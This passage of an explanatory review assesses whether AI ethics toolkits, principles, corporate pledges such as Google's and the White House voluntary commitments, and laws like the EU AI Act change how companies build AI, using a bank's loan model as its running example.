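Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is a more basic problem for the review's grid, which suits a team that gathers data and trains its own model. A bank that wants a chatbot will usually pay to use another company's model, so it has no use for a tool for choosing training data.

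Toolmakers have begun to address this. About a third of the impact assessments that Ayling and Chapman examined deal with buying AI systems. The tools that Kuehnert and colleagues collected include PyRIT, Microsoft's software for probing generative AI for risks, and a method for detecting whether a developer trained a text-generating model on a particular person's writing. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on 12 risks of generative AI. AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, need different checks, because the bank can't learn from good records of training data what an agent might do with a customer's account.

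### What happened when people used them

The evidence from workplaces is more encouraging, though still thin. In a project that RAi UK describes, managers at the technology company Kainos used a set of cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation, and researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards and reported that the questions gave their teams structure, encouraged them to reflect and helped them draw up a plan of action. Holding physical cards engaged people more than reading points on a board.

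The cards also prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job at all, which few toolkits do, according to RAi UK. The managers worried about the extra time and how some clients might react, and they struggled to identify all the stakeholders. Kainos came to see the approach as good for business because it could improve the overall result, even if it might not speed up a project. This is good evidence that people can use the cards and find them helpful, but weaker evidence that the cards improve the resulting products, because the managers were judging their own work and Kainos was a partner in the project.

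In *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) studied a tool over a longer period by interviewing 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas since 2021. The Canvas is a single page of questions about a project's data, the people it affects and its possible harms. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, publishes it and counted 3,525 downloads in 2024.

Some interviewees described what had happened after they used the Canvas. Two had used it to show that a project was too risky to go ahead. Five said it had allowed projects to proceed because people saw that they could deal with their concerns. Others added items to a project's risk register or wrote an assessment for senior managers. One recalled technical staff who had no interest in ethics until they worked through the questions. Stopping a project is a much bigger result than satisfying a user, and it is closer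 to a measure of effectiveness than most of the evaluations that Berman and colleagues read.

However, nobody had formally evaluated whether the Canvas changed anything, and a risky project might have been cancelled even without it. People who ran workshops for other organisations often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results. Several thought one to three hours was too short to assess a project properly. Those who worked on AI were unsure how much of it the Canvas covered, and one noted that the Canvas had nothing on the environment.

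The interviewees were also mostly enthusiasts. Worth and colleagues disclose that seven of them worked for the Open Data Institute and that two of the researchers worked there part-time. This probably made reports of stopped projects more common in the interviews than among everyone who downloaded the page, though it doesn't make those reports false.

The follow-up to a workshop depended heavily on who attended. The Canvas helped people spot a risk, but someone with expertise and authority then had to act on it. In one organisation, an interviewee used a Canvas workshop to convince senior staff that data ethics was worth their attention. The organisation then made a range of ethics activities compulsory, with strict requirements to act on any concerns those activities raised.

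## If tools are not enough, what would make companies act on their principles?

The organisation that made its ethics activities compulsory did so because its senior staff chose to. Morley, Floridi, Kinsey and Elhalal wanted an arrangement that would depend less on goodwill, and they proposed one with two colleagues in *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021). Their 2020 review had found the tools immature and hard to use. *Ethics as a Service* starts from the harsher verdict that the tools "fail to operationalise AI ethics effectively".

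Morley and her colleagues ran no new trials to support this. In the same passage, they say there is little evidence that any of the tools makes AI systems easier to govern. This lack of evidence is a good reason to be unsure whether the tools work, but it doesn't show that they fail.

Their other arguments are better. Nobody tests the tools as strictly as the tools are supposed to test AI systems, so a team can pick whichever one gives a convenient answer. Many tools also diagnose a problem without helping to fix it. The bank might learn from software that its loan data is biased but have no idea what to do next. And teams often treat a tool as a test to pass once and then forget, which can make them more complacent than if they had never used it.

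### Sharing the work with an outside board

The name "Ethics as a Service" comes from cloud computing. A company can rent finished software that it can hardly change, rent bare servers and build everything itself, or take a middle option and rent a platform on which it builds its own applications. Morley and colleagues wanted an ethical equivalent of the platform, in which outsiders and the company would share the work.

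At the bank, an independent board of people from several fields would negotiate a code of ethics with everyone the loan model might affect, including borrowers. The board would also set a process for the bank to follow when deciding whether this is the right system to build, checking that it is being built properly, and checking that it still behaves as intended once live. The board would offer a choice of tools and regularly audit the whole bank's conduct. The bank's staff would decide what "fair" means for loans, pick the tools and publish their reasons, along with who made each decision and when.

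Morley and colleagues split the work between outside and internal auditors because neither group can do it well alone. Outside auditors often lack access to the system and arrive after launch, when the system may already have hurt somebody. Internal auditors can see everything but have a reason to judge their employer leniently. Leaving ethics entirely to outsiders could also lead employees to think it is somebody else's job.

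The proposal has two large gaps. The board is supposed to offer tools proven to work, but hardly any exist. "From What to How" also leaves open who picks the board's members, whether they are paid and who decides to stop a harmful project. If the bank appoints the board, pays it and can ignore it, the board is just another adviser. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but it was to have no veto over them.

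Digital Catapult tried part of the idea with start-ups, combining consultations and an independent ethics board with a four-level framework: the five principles, seven plainer instructions such as "consider the business model", questions for the team, and software. Morley and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether the full arrangement would work in practice. Even a successful pilot would provide little evidence about reluctant companies, because these start-ups had chosen to work with Digital Catapult.

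### Are the principles themselves the problem?

Brent Mittelstadt, a colleague of Morley and Floridi at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted that principles could do for AI what they had done for medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, names four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

| Medicine has | AI development |
|---|---|
| A common aim, and a duty to put the patient first | Companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders |
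| A long professional history with clear norms | Developers come from many fields, and their codes of ethics are short and theoretical |
| Proven methods for turning principles into practice | Researchers have mostly tried such methods in universities |
| Legal and professional accountability | Few sanctions exist outside areas such as data protection, and most developers have no licence to lose |

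A doctor who mistreats a patient can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise. If a developer at the bank ignores the code of ethics of a professional body such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the ACM can at most expel her, and she can go on writing loan models.

Hospitals also have budgets to meet, and private companies develop many drugs. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. If so, medicine's common aim, the first item in the table, depends partly on the law, the fourth. Medicine adopted the Nuremberg Code after Nazi doctors' experiments, and the United States passed its National Research Act in 1974 after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Doctors did not arrive at these rules just by agreeing on good principles, so the comparison with medicine mainly supports giving AI principles some legal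 force. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

Morley and colleagues use medicine to argue the opposite. They say it shows that people can put abstract principles into practice, so the effort is not futile. But they add that medical ethics has always combined principles with law, policies and procedures, and the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

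Morley and colleagues also compare principles to a constitution. People don't fault a country's constitution for not regulating medical appliances, because more detailed laws do that. This is a fair answer to the complaint that principles are too abstract, but not to the complaint about enforcement. Courts can apply a constitution against the government, and a government usually can't rewrite it alone, whereas a company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes.

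Luke Munn of Western Sydney University went much further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. In Munn's view, they are meaningless because a company can define words like "sustainability" to suit itself; even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated because ethics counts for little in the industry where developers work and the degree courses they come from. They are toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them. Munn thinks they are also dangerous, since they take up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere.

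The charge that AI ethics principles are toothless is convincing, but calling them "useless" goes too far. A vague principle can have a purpose. If two reasonable measures of fairness conflict, a guideline can let the bank decide which to use but require it to choose one, explain the choice and tell applicants. Some guidelines are also far more specific than the ones Munn attacks, and one set turns its principles into more than 70 requirements. Not all of these help much, though. One requires a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", which any company could say it has.

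Much of what Munn recommends instead is already part of AI ethics. He wants developers to consult the people most at risk, audit their systems and document their datasets and models. Many guidelines recommend consultation and audits, and the documentation templates are the kind of tool the review collected. Munn also gives no evidence that the money spent on principles would otherwise have gone to better projects.

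### Does reading a code change anything?

The experiment Hagendorff relied on is a more direct test of whether a code of ethics changes decisions, and the code made no detectable difference to people's answers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was built on the ACM's code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

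So the control group had also just heard that ethics mattered to their new employer. The experiment compared a particular code with a general appeal to ethics, and participants might have answered differently if the company had never mentioned ethics.

Some of the dilemmas also left little room for improvement. In one, students chose between working late at the office and copying the code onto a personal drive to finish at home. Of the 29 students who saw the ACM's code of ethics, 27 chose the office, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. On other questions, the groups were too small to reveal a moderate effect. When asked about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code of ethics picked the first option, against 44% of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

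News stories may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look clean during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. But McNamara and colleagues did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who did may already have been more interested in ethics.

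Studies of codes of ethics in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain some of this. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

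### Google changes its principles

The review warned that nothing stops a company from replacing its principles when they become inconvenient or make it less competitive. Google's actions since then are a good test of that warning.

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of principles.

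Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. This was much more specific than "do no harm". But Google added that "this list may evolve", and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how Google would be accountable for following it.

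On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the reasons given by two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

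The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected that Google had replaced clear promises with vague ones. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), it called on the company to honour its earlier commitments and put preventing harm before profit.

A company can honestly change its mind about working with its country's armed forces. The executives' argument is a weaker reason for dropping the surveillance pledge, because the pledge had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms, and a democracy should be able to defend itself without such surveillance.

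Soon after the change, in 2026, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation. Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google's 2018 pledge ruled out building AI for weapons even with oversight. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others signed similar contracts.

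Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI principles. That may well be true, and the contracts could pass because the current principles no longer contain the pledges. The principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken these promises.

Several employees left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former employee, describes fighting the deal from the inside and accuses powerful people of failing to keep their ethics promises under pressure. Employees had succeeded in ending a contract in 2018, and Mittelstadt saw some hope in protests at Google. But he thought it unacceptable for the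 public to have to depend on the personal convictions of developers, who often suffer serious consequences for acting on them.

The Google case confirms that a company can drop a principle and give competition as a reason. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the 2018 pledges lasted more than six years.

### How many promises do companies keep?

A study of promises made to the US government covers more companies. In 2023, fifteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered each question using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two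 researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business or required nothing of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief could copy, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real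 resources or authority.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A point doesn't prove much either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies would have done the same things without making any promise.

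Companies act on at least some of their voluntary commitments, and the largest AI developers document more than the others. But the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments say exactly what a company must do and what evidence would show that it has done so.

Developers also seem to write down the principles that help them with their own work. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 files of standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. They found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files, more than a sceptic like Munn might expect. The statements were mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. But they mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks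 aim to protect users and society. The agents also may not follow the instructions.

### What law adds

AI ethics professionals interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) said they already persuade product teams to make changes by appealing to regulation or product quality. These arguments did not work for the wider range of ethical concerns. If the bank's ethics officer can point to a possible fine, the developers will probably listen, but she will have a harder time persuading them if her only concern is the loan model's effect on a neighbourhood.

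The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends what she can point to. It turns several requirements from the European Commission's voluntary 2019 guidelines into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness:

| 2019 guidelines | AI Act | What it means for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Loan officers must be able to understand the model's limits, overrule a score and stop the system |
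| Data governance | Article 10 | Developers must examine the training data for possible biases |
| Transparency | Article 13 | Developers must supply instructions that describe the model's accuracy and limits |

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems like the loan model. The Act also left some of the guidelines voluntary. For example, it mostly encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct on protecting the environment.

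Morley and colleagues wrote before the Act existed, but they did not expect any law to replace ethics. They thought legislation alone neither protects people enough nor gives companies enough reason to build AI that is good for society. With the loan model, for example, Article 14 requires that an officer can overrule a score, but the bank still has to decide when she should, and whether to use a score for people in financial trouble at all. Ethics also depends on law, because laws on trade secrets and consumer data can keep auditors out. They acknowledge that some ethics audits may be impossible unless legislators change those laws.

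Critics often complain that AI ethics encourages box-ticking. Munn says this of principles, and Morley and colleagues say it of tools. Legal compliance can become box-ticking too. The bank could provide human oversight on paper by naming a loan officer as overseer and giving her a button to overrule the model, but then expect her to process a score every ten seconds. A company can also treat the legal minimum as the whole of ethics, as many practitioners in a 2021 survey by Morley and colleagues seemed to do with data protection.

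A regulator can ask how often the officer has overruled a score and fine the bank if the oversight is a sham, but nobody can fine a company for filling in a voluntary checklist carelessly. This helps only if the regulator has enough staff and expertise to check whether the paperwork reflects what the bank does.

Law also helps the bank that was afraid to go first. If its rivals have to examine their data and train their loan officers too, the bank is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so.
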